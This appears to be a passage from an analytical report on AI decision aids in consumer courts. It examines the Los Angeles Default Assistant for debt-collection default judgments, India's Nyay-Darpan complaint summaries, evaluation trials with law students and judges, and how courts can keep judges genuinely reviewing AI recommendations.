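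The two possible answers are also rather coarse. "Not Satisfied" can mean that the file proves the debt is too old, or that the tool found nothing on the subject. The team's human reviewers could also choose "Unclear", but did so in only 11 of 8,400 answers. When the team assessed the tool, it counted those answers as "Not Satisfied" because it wanted the tool to flag any case that needs a closer look. That is sensible for deciding what to flag, but the reviewer who receives the flag still needs to know which kind of problem to look for. A third label, "No evidence found", would make this clear with little extra work.

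### A debt that is 55 days too old

California gives creditors four years to sue on a written contract or an account. Public.Law's *Code of Civil Procedure section 337* adds that after that, nobody may sue to collect the debt, and that only section 360 can extend the period. According to California Courts, a debtor who wants the judge to consider this defence has to include it in the formal response to the lawsuit. In a default case there is no response, so the defence won't come up unless the court looks for it.

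Suppose a debt buyer sues over an old credit card balance on 10 March 2026. The invented file leads to these answers:

| Question | What the file shows | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the complaint give a date of last payment? | page 2: 14 June 2022 | Satisfied |
| Does sworn evidence support that date? | page 38, a card statement: last payment on 14 January 2022 | Not Satisfied |
| Did the debt buyer sue within four years of a proven date? | the four years ended on 14 January 2026 | Not Satisfied |

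If the date in the complaint were right, the debt buyer would have until 14 June 2026 to sue. Counting from the date in the card statement, it sued 55 days too late. Someone may have typed 06 instead of 01 by mistake. A tool that read only the complaint would pass the claim, which is why the requirement is for a date that the evidence supports. The reviewer can confirm the result with two pages and one calculation.

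If the search misses page 38, the second and third answers are still "Not Satisfied", because the tool has no proven date. But the reviewer may now think a document is missing and invite the debt buyer to supply it. Worledge and colleagues class a debt that is too old as a reason to reject the request outright, so a correct answer based on the wrong reason could still lead to the wrong outcome.

A small purchase can change whether a claim was filed in time. Suppose the debtor made the last payment in January 2022 but bought a sandwich with the card on 20 March that year. KGACLC's *Collection Lawsuit Defense Manual* (2024), from a community law centre in Santa Clara, counts the four years from the last payment or the last use of the card, whichever is later. California Courts' *Resolving debt before a lawsuit* likewise treats both purchases and payments as activity. On that basis, the debt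 buyer had until 20 March 2026 to sue and did so ten days before the deadline. The tool checks only the last payment, so it would wrongly flag the claim as late.

Its first question is also narrower than the statute. Section 1788.58 lets the debt buyer state either the date of default or the date of the last payment, so a complaint with only the date of default would fail the check even though it complies with the section.

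Neither of those guides is a ruling. The National Consumer Law Center's *Shortening the Limitations Period on Credit Card Collection Lawsuits* describes the calculation for card debts as "surprisingly complicated". A court can reasonably use the last payment as a warning sign, but not as the final answer. The screen could prompt the reviewer to check whether the debtor used the card after the last payment.

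### Writing a new answer key

Developers need case files with known correct answers to improve a tool and to test whether it works. A court has thousands of past decisions that are free to use, but Worledge and colleagues decided against using them because the court had made them under heavy time pressure. It had refused none of the 92 requests in one random sample, so a program that always answered "Satisfied" would have agreed with it on all of them, even though six had defects that should have ruled out judgment.

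The team therefore produced its own answers. A practising lawyer led the work under a law professor's supervision, and judges and court attorneys helped revise the written guidelines over several rounds. The lawyer then trained law students to apply them. Three students independently answered the questions for each case, and the team treated the majority answer as correct. The term "expert labels" slightly overstates the experts' role, since they wrote the instructions but students did most of the reading.

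How far the students agreed shows how hard the questions are. On the last payment and the time limit they agreed 88% of the time, which sounds better than it is. Most files are fine, so two people who gave out "Satisfied" at random in the same proportions would already agree on about 70%. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

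Here kappa is (0.88 − 0.70) ÷ (1 − 0.70), or 0.60, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The team could calculate kappa for five requirements, and it ranged from 0.50 for the charge-off balance to 0.77 for the debtor's address. If trained people with written guidelines disagree about a balance, a court can't expect a tool to settle every such question. The majority vote corrects some mistakes, but two students can make the same one.

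The team used 20 of the files to improve the search queries and instructions, and kept 168 for testing. They didn't train the language model on the answers.

This approach has a weakness that more students wouldn't fix, because the tool and the students follow the same breakdown of the law into sub-requirements. In the sandwich example, the students would also have counted from the last payment and marked the claim as too late, so a test would score the tool's answer as correct. Comparing the tool's answers with the new labels can reveal where it misapplies the guidelines, but not mistakes in the guidelines themselves. A court that copies this method should ask a lawyer who didn't help write the guidelines to decide a few dozen files directly from the statute.

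### Nyay-Darpan: six summaries and five judgments

Indian consumer complaints range from faulty phones to medical negligence, which makes them harder to reduce to a fixed list of requirements, so Bhattacharyya and colleagues chose summaries instead. Nyay-Darpan turns the complaint and the other side's written reply into a six-part summary: an overview, the sector, the disputed issues, the consumer's evidence, the other side's evidence, and the remedies the consumer wants.

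In one example, the buyer of an iPhone says it was defective from the first day and that the replacement failed too. Apple's side replies that the service centre couldn't identify an exact defect and that the later complaints were frivolous. The issues include whether the warranty covered the phone. The buyer wants a refund of 18,740 rupees with 18% annual interest, or a new phone, plus 30,000 rupees in compensation and 20,000 for legal costs.

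The system uses a separate prompt for each part, with its own limit on length. The team compared this with a single prompt that asked for everything at once. Legal experts rated 150 summaries from each version. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, with separate prompts that led it through each task step by step:

| Experts' rating | One prompt | Separate prompts |
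|---|---|---|
| Overview accurate (out of 5) | 3.11 | 4.25 |
| Overview not oversimplified (out of 5) | 3.23 | 4.19 |
| Overview includes the critical facts (out of 5) | 2.94 | 3.14 |
| Issues accurate (out of 5) | 2.76 | 3.50 |
| Evidence lists correct | 16% | 67% |
| Issues in the right format | 75% | 67% |
| Sector correct | 33% | 60% |
| Remedies correct | 33% | 75% |

Splitting the task clearly helped, most of all with the evidence, but the result still isn't good enough to rely on. In a third of the summaries, an item of evidence was invented, omitted or misdescribed. The average score of 3.14 for critical facts is also poor, because a 3 means that several important facts are missing. The paper's text gives an average above 4 for all four of the five-point ratings, but its table shows 3.14 and 3.50 for two of them. Each summary went through only one round of rating, so there's no measure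 of how far the experts would have agreed.

Another headline figure, the 97% "semantic similarity" between the system's summaries and the experts', is not very informative because every version scored between 96% and 98%, including the single prompt that got the evidence right 16% of the time. The team also tried GPT-4o mini as an automatic rater. Its ratings correlated strongly with the experts' on the sector (0.86) but much less on whether the issues were accurate (0.43), and it accepted only 37% of the evidence lists from the version in the right-hand column. An automatic rater is therefore least reliable on the part that takes the most legal judgment.

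The bigger difference from the Los Angeles design is that the summaries contain no page references. An entry such as "CE2: Purchase bill" lists the bill without giving its location or contents. To find out whether a list is among the faulty third, a commission member has to read the file, so the summary saves no time. A developer could add a page number and an exact quote to each entry and run the same search for the quote in the original. This would catch invented evidence but not omitted documents.

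Once it has the overview and the sector, Nyay-Darpan searches a database of 570 judgments for the five most similar. It compares the new overview with short briefs of past judgments in the same sector. The team tried three methods of comparison. The first compares meanings, using lists of numbers much as the Los Angeles tool does. The second, BM25, compares the words themselves, and the third combines the two with equal weight. Legal experts then marked which of the five judgments were relevant.

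Word matching with DeepSeek's small model had the highest precision, 0.79, meaning that about four of the five judgments were relevant. Comparing meanings reached 0.76 with the same model, and the hybrid only 0.65. The paper's analysis calls the hybrid the best method overall, but its table ranks the hybrid last for every model tested. Either the analysis or the table could be wrong, so a developer should test all three methods until the team corrects the paper.

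Precision also doesn't count relevant judgments that the search missed. If the system returns five judgments, four of them relevant, but misses a decisive ruling against the consumer, the score is still 0.80. The search task is also fairly easy. If the 570 judgments were spread evenly over the 23 sectors in the team's set of 152 case files, each sector would have about 25, and some of any 25 insurance rulings will resemble a new insurance dispute.

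DeepSeek's model did well at the search mainly because it identified the sector correctly 95% of the time. It was much worse than Llama at listing the remedies (48% against 75%). Because each part has its own prompt, a developer could use DeepSeek's model for the sector and Llama for the remedies. All the models tested are small enough for a commission to run on its own computers, which would keep the parties' documents on site.

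Sorting cases by sector can exclude useful precedents, and better models won't fix this. The models had the most difficulty with the case of a retired employee who said the authorities had miscalculated his monthly pension of 350 rupees. The authorities replied that he wasn't a consumer in the legal sense and had complained too late. Either objection could decide the case, and neither is specific to a sector. The most useful precedent on late complaints might concern a refrigerator, and a search limited to the pension case's sector would miss it.

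Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested Nyay-Darpan on collected case files and don't describe testing it at a commission. It's unclear whether any Indian commission was using it or a similar system in 2026.

### When the law changes after launch

Everything so far assumes that the law stays the same. On 21 March 2023, the EU's Court of Justice changed it for thousands of diesel suits at once, in a case against Mercedes (C-100/21). Until then, a German buyer generally had to prove that the manufacturer had caused the harm intentionally and immorally. The Court held that the EU rules on approving new cars also protect individual buyers, who must be able to claim compensation from the manufacturer if an illegal device has harmed them. In June, Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied that judgment, ruling that negligence was enough and that a buyer who kept the car could usually claim between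 5% and 15% of the price.

Such a ruling causes problems for a tool like OLGA, which matches diesel appeals to orders that the judges have already written. One category might cover appeals with no sign of intent and link them to an order telling the buyer that the appeal will probably fail. After March 2023, the tool could extract every feature correctly, propose the right category and still produce the wrong order. The court would also need facts that may have mattered less before, such as the car's mileage and remaining value, which can reduce the compensation. It isn't clear how Stuttgart's judges adapted their categories.

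Tools that search for similar judgments have the same problem, but it is harder to see. A database of diesel rulings from before the change would contain many dismissals, and the closest match to a new appeal might well be one of them. Nyay-Darpan ranks judgments by similarity alone, so an outdated ruling can come first. At a minimum, the screen should show the date of each judgment and a warning if the judgment predates a change in the law that the court has recorded.

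In California the text of the law has been fairly stable. Counsel Stack's *California § 1788.58* gives 2021 as the year of that section's latest amendment, and Counsel Stack's *California § 1788.60* lists none since the legislature added the section in 2013. The court's interpretation of the law is less settled. Several Los Angeles judges were considering a stricter approach to the hearsay rules, which govern the use of out-of-court statements as evidence. If they adopt it, a declaration that is good enough today might fail under the same statute, and a developer who follows only new legislation would miss the change.

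The law scholar Rebecca Crootof raised a broader worry in her 2019 essay *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In*. Worledge and colleagues summarise it as a risk that the law may develop more slowly if courts depend on software with a high technical overhead. They built the Default Assistant so that a developer can add, change or remove one requirement with little effect on the others. They still regard the problem as unsolved, because the court's rules take more work and skill to change once they are in software.

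Courts without AI are also slow to adapt, so the worry can be overstated. California's rules for debt buyers took effect in January 2014, yet California Courts noted in a 2017 proposal that the general form for requesting a default judgment didn't mention them. Judges may also be more willing to adopt a stricter hearsay rule, which means more reading for every case, if software finds the relevant passages for them. A corrected instruction in the software reaches every reviewer the next morning, whereas people can keep an old habit even after several training sessions.

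Even so, Crootof has a point about how much work an update takes. Rewriting an instruction to a language model may take ten minutes, but the court then has to test the new version, and the old answer key no longer applies. If three people each went through all 168 test files at 14.1 minutes per file, they would need about 118 hours in total. A change to one requirement would take less, but the work would probably fall to court attorneys who are already short of time. The court will be tempted to leave the old rule in place, or judges will be tempted to avoid a new reading of the law because the tool can't handle it yet.

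Before launch, a court can prepare for rulings that make a check outdated. Each check should show the date a judge last approved it, and one judge needs the authority to switch off a single check on the day of a ruling, without waiting for the vendor. The court can then use the tool's logs to list the undecided cases that went through the old version and have people review them again. Reviewers will have to do that check by hand until the new version has passed its test, and the court should give them extra time for it.

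## Testing the tool with the people who will use it

A court should test whether its reviewers decide better with a tool than without it. Measuring the tool's accuracy isn't enough, because people may ignore its correct recommendations, accept its wrong ones or use the time they save to check its output. The only published trial on consumer cases seems to be the one in Los Angeles, where law students who used the Default Assistant made about half as many mistakes per requirement and worked a quarter faster. But most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms, and the files contained too few serious defects to show whether the tool helps people catch them.

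### A good tool that didn't help

Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) describe in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* how a tool can perform well on its own and still make no difference in practice. They built a language model tool for Colorado's unemployment office that drafts follow-up questions when a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended. Eight officials worked through old claims, using the tool in some weeks and not in others. Six quality reviewers then compared the questionnaires without knowing who or what had written them.

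The reviewers preferred the model's unedited drafts in 54% of comparisons and the questionnaires the office had originally sent in 31%. All eight officials called the tool useful, but it saved them an average of only four seconds per claim, which could easily be chance. The questionnaires they wrote with it were, on average, no better than those they wrote alone. On harder claims, they spent as much time editing the draft as it had saved them.

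The old questionnaires were a weak standard. Even without the tool, the officials beat them by 56% to 26%, perhaps because they had no backlog to worry about or took more care during an experiment. In a before-and-after comparison, all of that improvement would have seemed to come from the software.

### What the Los Angeles court missed

A court also needs to know how many mistakes it makes now. Worledge and colleagues checked 188 debt-buyer cases in which the Los Angeles court had granted default judgment, using the law students' majority answers as the standard.

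| Share of cases | Type of defect | What the court should have done |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | debt too old, no valid declaration or no proof of who owns the debt | refuse judgment |
| 10% | amounts in the request and the complaint don't match | reduce the judgment |
| 32% | technical errors, such as an address without sworn evidence | have the debt buyer amend its papers |

A case can have more than one type of defect, so the shares shouldn't be added together. The most serious group contains only seven or eight cases, and with a sample of this size the true share could plausibly be between 2% and 8%. Worledge and colleagues estimate that the court may grant over a thousand erroneous judgments a year. For 30,000 requests, a share of 2% to 8% would mean about 600 to 2,400 erroneous judgments, assuming that cases brought by original lenders, which the audit left out, have similar defects.

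The audit covers only judgments the court granted, so it can't show how often the court wrongly refuses a sound request. A defect in the papers also doesn't prove the debtor owed nothing.

An earlier draft, *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* by Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, covered only 100 audited cases and a slightly different set of trial results, so other figures are in circulation. The main gain in accuracy in that draft was 5.6% instead of 6.0%.

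### The trial with 66 law students

The team randomly divided 66 law students into two groups. All of them first had 80 minutes of training, which the team had designed with a court attorney who specialises in default judgments. The groups then went to separate rooms and used websites that were identical except that one showed the tool's recommendations and quotes. Each student received 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each, and had to mark every requirement as "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied".

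The analysis compares 204 evaluations in each group. (Twelve cases for each of 33 students would make 396, and it isn't clear why the number is so much lower.)

Accuracy on the average requirement rose by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88% to about 94%. This is the 6.0% relative improvement given in the paper's summary, and it means that mistakes fell from about 12 per hundred answers to 6. The average time per requirement fell by 12.8 seconds, or 25.9%. The students' confidence barely changed, which is mildly reassuring, since a tool that raised confidence more than accuracy would be dangerous.

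The table shows the share of correct answers. The "always 'Satisfied'" column, calculated from the number of defects, shows how a reviewer who approved everything would have scored.

| Requirement | Defects in 204 | Always "Satisfied" | Tool alone | Unassisted students | Assisted students | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment and time limit | 32 | 84% | 87% | 78% | 88% | 34% |
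| Charge-off balance | 14 | 93% | 94% | 86% | 95% | 30% |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 91% | 89% | 85% | 92% | 31% |
| Chain of title | 6 | 97% | 92% | 88% | 93% | 18% |
| Agreement to the debt | 0 | 100% | 96% | 95% | 98% | 7% |
| Sworn declaration | 0 | 100% | 98% | 97% | 99% | 30% |
| Request matches complaint | 18 | 91% | 93% | 90% | 91% | 24% |

The gains in accuracy are statistically significant (unlikely to be due to chance) only for the first three requirements. The time savings are significant for every requirement except the chain of title and the agreement to the debt. The tool helped most where a reviewer has to search many pages for one fact, presumably because checking a date on a quoted page is quicker than searching the file for it.

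Across seven requirements, students without the tool took just under six minutes per case, and those with it took about four and a quarter. Court attorneys have four minutes on average. Even with the tool, then, the students took slightly longer than attorneys now have, so a court would be mistaken to treat "25.9% faster" as a reason to cut staff.

### Counting defects and false alarms separately

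A reviewer who always answered "Satisfied" would average 94% accuracy, the same as the assisted students, but would miss every defect. Because most of the correct answers are "Satisfied", overall accuracy mainly reflects how often people approve files that have no defects. A court should therefore count found defects and false alarms separately.

Worledge and colleagues publish two rates that make this possible. Recall is the share of defects that the reviewers flag, and precision is the share of their flags that are correct. From these:

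defects found = defects × recall

false alarms = (defects found ÷ precision) − defects found

For the last payment and time limit, the unassisted students had a recall of 0.91 and a precision of 0.41. They found about 29 of the 32 defects (32 × 0.91) and raised about 42 false alarms ((29 ÷ 0.41) − 29). The assisted students had a recall of 0.97 and a precision of 0.57, so they found about 31 defects and raised about 23 false alarms. The tool thus helped them find about two more defects and avoid about 19 false alarms.

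The same calculation works for every requirement that had any defects:

| Requirement | Defects | Found, unassisted | Found, assisted | False alarms, unassisted | False alarms, assisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment and time limit | 32 | 29 | 31 | 42 | 23 |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 13 | 12 | 25 | 9 |
| Request matches complaint | 18 | 11 | 17 | 13 | 18 |
| Charge-off balance | 14 | 11 | 12 | 26 | 9 |
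| Chain of title | 6 | 3 | 3 | 22 | 11 |
| Total | 89 | 67 | 75 | 128 | 70 |

False alarms nearly halved, and the number of defects found rose by eight. Six of those eight come from one requirement, the match between request and complaint, where overall accuracy hardly changed because false alarms also rose. Worledge and colleagues attribute the change in recall there to only one or two cases. That fits their table only if several students reviewed the same defective file, so the six extra finds are weaker evidence than finds in six different files would be.

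Recall fell on one requirement, the debtor's address, from 0.68 to 0.63, but this is a difference of one defect out of 19 and probably means nothing. Both groups missed about a third of the address defects, which is more worrying because a wrong address is one reason a debtor may never hear about the lawsuit.

Small changes in the data can reverse such results. Recall on the charge-off balance fell from 0.82 to 0.76 with the tool in the earlier draft, but rose from 0.79 to 0.86 in the later version. In both versions, the two groups differ by a single defect.

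The evidence is thinnest for the most serious mistakes, because only 11 of the 204 evaluations involved a defect that should have stopped the judgment altogether. Unassisted students caught eight of them and assisted students caught nine. Among the 193 evaluations without such a defect, wrong rejections on these grounds fell from about 35 to 17 with the tool. The tool clearly made these students less likely to reject sound files, but it isn't clear whether it also helped them stop defective ones.

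### When the recommendation was wrong

Judging by its accuracy rates, the tool got roughly 100 of its 1,428 recommendations wrong. The assisted students caught most of these mistakes. To measure over-reliance, Worledge and colleagues counted the cases in which assisted students followed a wrong recommendation on a requirement that unassisted students had judged correctly. They found a few such cases for each requirement. The tool's correct answers saved students from a mistake more often than this, so the tool helped overall.

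That is a good result for a first test, but it is weak evidence of how people will use the tool after six months. The students had just finished training and knew they were in an experiment. A court attorney who has seen the tool get 200 files right has much less reason to open the next link.

People using the tool usually did one to three percentage points better than the tool alone, though this difference wasn't statistically significant. They did worse on the match between request and complaint, with 91% against the tool's 93%, so adding a human reviewer doesn't guarantee a better answer.

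### The test with swapped names

Worledge and colleagues also tested whether the tool treats defendants differently by race or gender. In 155 cases, they replaced the defendant's name throughout the file with names commonly associated with Asian, Black, Hispanic or White women and men. The tool assessed each case eight times, once for each combination of race and gender.

The largest difference in average accuracy was 0.76 percentage points, between women's and men's names. The team also tested whether the differences fell within two percentage points, the margin it considered small enough to ignore, and every comparison passed. This makes sense, because finding a date on a card statement leaves little room for opinions about the person named on it.

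But the test has the same weakness as the accuracy figures. With seven requirements, 155 cases produce 1,085 answers, about 70 of which would concern real defects. The largest difference is about eight answers. If all eight were missed defects, the tool would have missed over a tenth more of the defects for one gender and still passed the test. A court should repeat the test and count missed defects separately.

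Names are only one possible source of bias. Worledge and colleagues mention that addresses and spending patterns still need testing too. The test also covered only the tool, but the person who decides whether to trust its recommendation sees the name as well.

### How far the results apply to a working court

Testing the tool with law students makes some sense, since the court is considering giving this work to law clerks. But the students were new to these cases, while court staff often have months of practice. Experienced reviewers may gain less from the tool because they already know where to look, or they may be better at spotting a wrong recommendation.

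The students' answers also depended on how the team ran the trial. If a student ran out of time, the website marked the remaining requirements as "Satisfied". An unfinished check therefore counted as a missed defect if the file was bad and as a correct answer if it was sound. This probably didn't happen often, since the average case took less than six minutes, but a court shouldn't copy the rule, because it records requirements as satisfied when nobody has checked them.

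The people who labelled the files agreed on the last payment and time limit only 88% of the time, so some of the alarms counted as false may have been correct, and a few students may have lost points for them.

All the files came from one court and one type of claim, and the tool used GPT-4.1, an old model by late 2026 standards. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes. But reviewers may check less when mistakes are rare, so nobody can work out from the newer model's accuracy how well it and its reviewers would perform together.

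The trial differed most from the court in how students performed without the tool. They caught eight of the 11 most serious defects and tended to reject too much. The court has the opposite problem, having granted judgment in every one of these cases. The unassisted students had a written checklist and up to ten minutes, and Worledge and colleagues acknowledge that the checklist alone may have improved their accuracy. A court might therefore get much of the benefit from a checklist and a few more minutes per file, without buying software. The trial can't settle this because it had no group that worked the way the court does.

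### Trials with judges

No published trial seems to have tested an AI tool with sitting judges on consumer cases. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports the largest trial with judges, which randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan to three groups. Two groups received JudgeGPT, a chatbot that searches Pakistani law, answers judges' questions and helps with drafting. It doesn't pre-assess files, and the judges used it for their general caseload.

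The researchers estimate that giving about 20% of a district's judges the chatbot and training in its use raised the number of cases the district resolved by 6.3%. Appeals didn't increase. The results are encouraging, but they don't show whether the decisions were correct. The 6.3% estimate is surprisingly large. If only the judges with the chatbot sped up, they must have resolved about 30% more cases on average, although they typed only around five requests a week each.

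Appeals would be an even poorer measure in debt-collection cases, because a debtor who never responded is unlikely to appeal. The training result is more useful for a court that plans a test. Judges who learned to use JudgeGPT in their own work logged in about 56 times each on average, while judges who had the chatbot but took only a general course on technology and law logged in about 10 times, and the control group had no access. If a court tests a tool with good training and then introduces it with a short email, it hasn't tested the tool under the conditions in which judges will use it.

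There is even less evidence about the other consumer tools. The Polish government's timetable for the Swiss-franc assistant includes dates for test environments, which can show that the software runs but not that judges decide better with it. Nobody has reported whether Indian commission members work better with Nyay-Darpan's summaries, and there is some reason to doubt that they do. Worledge and colleagues cite an experiment with 206 law students in which highlighting passages in legal complaints cut the time by 30% without a measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

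The Default Assistant may soon get a better test. Stanford University's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (August 2026) reports that the researchers have new funding to pilot and evaluate it inside the Los Angeles court, where they had already planned a year-long study. The funding programme supports projects for up to three years. No results from the court were available when the announcement was published.

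### A test protocol for a court

A court can copy much of the Los Angeles design and fix its main weaknesses. The steps below are for a tool that checks requirements in debt claims.

1. Decide what counts as success before anyone sees a result. For example, the court might adopt the tool only if assisted reviewers miss no more serious defects than unassisted ones and save at least a minute per file. Without such a rule, somebody will always find a number that improved.

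2. Use closed cases and label them again. Two people should answer the questions for each file independently, and a lawyer who didn't write the guidelines should settle their disagreements. Past judgments won't do as an answer key.

3. Include enough defective files. To have an 80% chance of confirming an improvement from 73% to 82% of serious defects caught, the size of the difference in Los Angeles, a court would need about 330 defective files in each group. At a defect rate of 4%, that means searching over 8,000 random files. About 60 per group would be enough to confirm a jump from 70% to 90%. The court can also make defective files by altering copies of sound ones, for instance by removing the page that proves a sale of the debt. It should mix them with ordinary files and not tell reviewers how many there are.

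4. Compare three groups. The first works as the court does today, the second gets a written checklist, and the third gets the checklist and the tool. If the second and third do equally well, the court can save its money.

5. Test the people who will do the work, with the training and time they will have. If attorneys have four minutes per file, a result at ten minutes isn't enough. A small court can follow Colorado and have each reviewer alternate between weeks with and without the tool, as long as nobody sees the same file twice. It should also look at individual results. In Colorado, the two officials who said the tool often helped them find new topics did write better questionnaires with it, which the average concealed.

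6. Plant some wrong recommendations. A tool may make too few mistakes in a short test to show whether reviewers notice them. The planted ones should include false "Satisfied" answers with a genuine but irrelevant quote, since those are the hardest to catch. This is safe with closed cases because no party's judgment depends on the answer.

7. Report missed serious defects, missed reductions, false alarms and time separately. Leave unfinished checks as unfinished. Repeat the count with swapped names, and record how often reviewers opened the original page.

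8. Move to live cases in stages. At first the tool should run in the background, so that staff can compare its answers with the court's decisions without showing them to the deciding judge. If that goes well, the court can randomly assign new requests to review with or without the tool for several months, and have a lawyer audit a sample from both groups. The sample must include files that everyone marked as satisfied, because that is where any missed defects will be.

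Step 2 needs to change for a tool that drafts judgments in flight claims, because there is no simple answer key for questions such as whether an airline should have had a spare aircraft ready. The court could give the same closed files to judges with and without the tool, and ask experienced colleagues to compare the judgments without knowing which ones were written with it, as Colorado did with its questionnaires. It should also check whether judges who see the tool's draft reach different results from judges who don't. If they do, the tool is influencing the decision, and the court has to find out whether those results are better before it goes further.

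## Organising review so that the judge really decides

A trial on closed cases can show that reviewers are able to catch a tool's mistakes, but whether they still look for them a year later depends on how the court organises their work. Studies of judges who use decision aids show little sign that they follow the advice blindly. Nearly all of these studies concern bail and sentencing, though, where judges have more material to weigh against the tool's advice than a reviewer has in a default case. No published trial seems to have tested the usual safeguards on consumer cases, so a court has to choose them partly by argument and keep measuring whether they work. All the safeguards take time, so a court that uses the time saved by the tool to cut staff will probably lose those safeguards.

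### How review turns into approval

A review can also fail through anchoring, which affects even people who check the tool's answer. They start from the first answer on the screen and don't move far enough away from it. Suppose a tool recommends "award 400 euros" for our passenger to Athens. A judge with automation bias never opens the airline's reply, while an anchored judge reads it as an objection to an award that already seems right. Making people open the file helps against automation bias but does little against anchoring.

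Time pressure makes checking less likely. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges in criminal cases, cites earlier work in which workload and personal thinking style affected how people respond to decision aids. Article 14 of the AI Act calls for awareness of automation bias, but awareness is little help to a judge with many files left and little time to review them.

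Disagreeing with a tool also takes more effort than agreeing. A reviewer can accept a recommendation with one click, but to reject it they have to find the right page, work out what went wrong and perhaps explain themselves to a judge. If accepting takes one minute and rejecting takes six, a reviewer with an average of four minutes per file has to take the extra time from other files. The difference is larger with tools that supply text, because accepting OLGA's category provides a finished order, while rejecting it may mean writing one.

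A court can make agreeing with the tool take as much effort as disagreeing. The Default Assistant already makes reviewers select an answer when they agree with it, but a click takes little effort. The court could have reviewers type the date or amount they read on the original page, whether they agree with the tool or not. If the court wants written reasons for departing from the tool, it should ask for equally long reasons for following the tool, or drop the requirement.

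People outside the court are unlikely to notice if review becomes a formality. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 people evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants considered algorithms' decisions less fair than humans' decisions. The gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even if that human barely scrutinised it. This effect was complete among White and conservative participants, but not among everyone. Public acceptance is therefore not evidence that anyone is really reviewing the cases.

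A losing party usually can't sue the judge either. In *Phillips v. Parlade*, a federal court in Nevada dismissed a claim against a state judge who had allegedly left a ruling entirely to AI, because judges are immune from such lawsuits. The court didn't decide whether she had used AI. Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* notes that the losing party can still appeal or file a disciplinary complaint. A debtor who never answered the lawsuit will rarely do either, so the court itself has to make sure that a judge really reviews the case.

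### What studies of judges found

The best-designed study is a randomised field trial on pretrial release in the United States, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe as the first of its kind. Across 1,891 cases, judges made some decisions with a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score based on nine factors, and others without one. Judges who received recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but their error rates in predicting who would reoffend didn't differ significantly from those of judges without them.

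The judges' 70% agreement with the score doesn't show that it persuaded anyone, because they would have made some of the same decisions anyway. If they would have agreed with the score in 65% of cases without seeing it, it changed very little. The comparison of outcomes is more informative, and it suggests that the tool neither helped nor harmed much.

Laboratory studies of bail and sentencing predictions also found modest effects. In one, participants changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice. In another, people with advice predicted better than people without it, but still did significantly worse than the algorithm alone. The law students in Los Angeles mostly did about as well as their tool or slightly better, probably because they could check a date against the page it came from. Participants in the prediction studies had no way to check whether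 a defendant would commit a crime in the future.

Judges may rely less on a tool as they get used to it. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied sentencing in Virginia, where an algorithm recommends which offenders could avoid prison, and found that its influence declined over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence so far doesn't suggest over-reliance, but they describe the research as at an early stage and want more long-term studies.

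However, frequent disagreement isn't always a good sign. In Virginia, judges who departed from the algorithm tended to show leniency based on an offender's age, job or marital status, but gave Black offenders longer sentences. A study of 62 bail judges by Angelova and colleagues (2025) found that some made better decisions than the algorithm and others made worse ones. The better judges seemed to pick useful facts out of the case reports, such as aggravating circumstances. The worse ones were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, a poor predictor of misconduct.

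These results apply only in part to consumer cases. A bail judge has information that the algorithm lacks, such as the defendant's behaviour in court, and can weigh it against the score. In a default case, the reviewer has the file and the tool's reading of it, but no opponent to point out a mistake. Judges may also distrust an abstract risk score, whereas they are more likely to trust a highlighted sentence from page 2, usually with good reason. Over-reliance is therefore more likely in a default case than the bail studies suggest. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review excluded document generation, so it offers no direct evidence on drafted judgments.

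Some of the older research they cite is less reassuring. Judges in a 1975 study claimed to consider many factors when setting bail but relied almost exclusively on the prosecutor's recommendation. In a later experiment, a two-factor rule best matched the decisions of 75.5% of participants. Experiments have also found anchoring among judges, including by numbers unrelated to the case. Judges therefore do rely on a first proposal, at least when it comes from a person they work with every day, but it is less clear whether they will trust an AI draft in the same way.

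### The Learned Hand pilot in Los Angeles

The Superior Court of Los Angeles County has been testing that kind of draft since February 2026. Its tool, Learned Hand, is separate from the Default Assistant and handles a wide range of civil motions, such as requests to decide a case without a trial. According to a joint announcement by Learned Hand and the court, judges upload the case materials and receive an organised record, research, analysis and draft text, with links to the sources. The Los Angeles Times article *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings* adds that the tool can use samples of a judge's writing to draft provisional decisions, called tentative rulings. The contract is worth roughly $314,000 and runs into early 2027.

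The court requires judges to review and edit a draft before they adopt it, but a judge could comply by changing two words. Officials also told the Los Angeles Times that AI-assisted orders would go through an independent review before publication. This could be the more useful safeguard if the reviewer reads the parties' papers and not just the draft.

Nathan Hochman, the county's district attorney, objects to judges seeing a proposed ruling before they have taken a position. Even when a human clerk proposes it, he said, it "greatly influences what the judge's position should be". A judge outside the pilot, who spoke anonymously, said that a draft becomes the judge's reference point even if the judge doesn't adopt it. The court's spokesman replied that research attorneys and clerks have long helped with summaries, analysis and drafts without replacing the judge's independent role.

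The reply doesn't really answer Hochman, because his objection already covers clerks. The reply shows that courts have accepted the risk of anchoring, not that the risk is small. But Hochman hasn't shown that an AI draft sways judges more than a clerk's draft does. The practical difference may be volume, because a clerk has time to write first drafts for only some motions, while a tool can produce one for every motion before the judge has read anything.

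Learned Hand's founder, Shlomo Klapper, makes the fair point that a court can test a machine for bias more easily than a person. But CalMatters reported in May that the company hadn't published results from its own tests of bias and accuracy. The tool's main check, Deep Verify, compares each sentence of a draft with the sources it cites. This should catch invented cases but doesn't reduce anchoring, since an accurate draft can also sway a judge.

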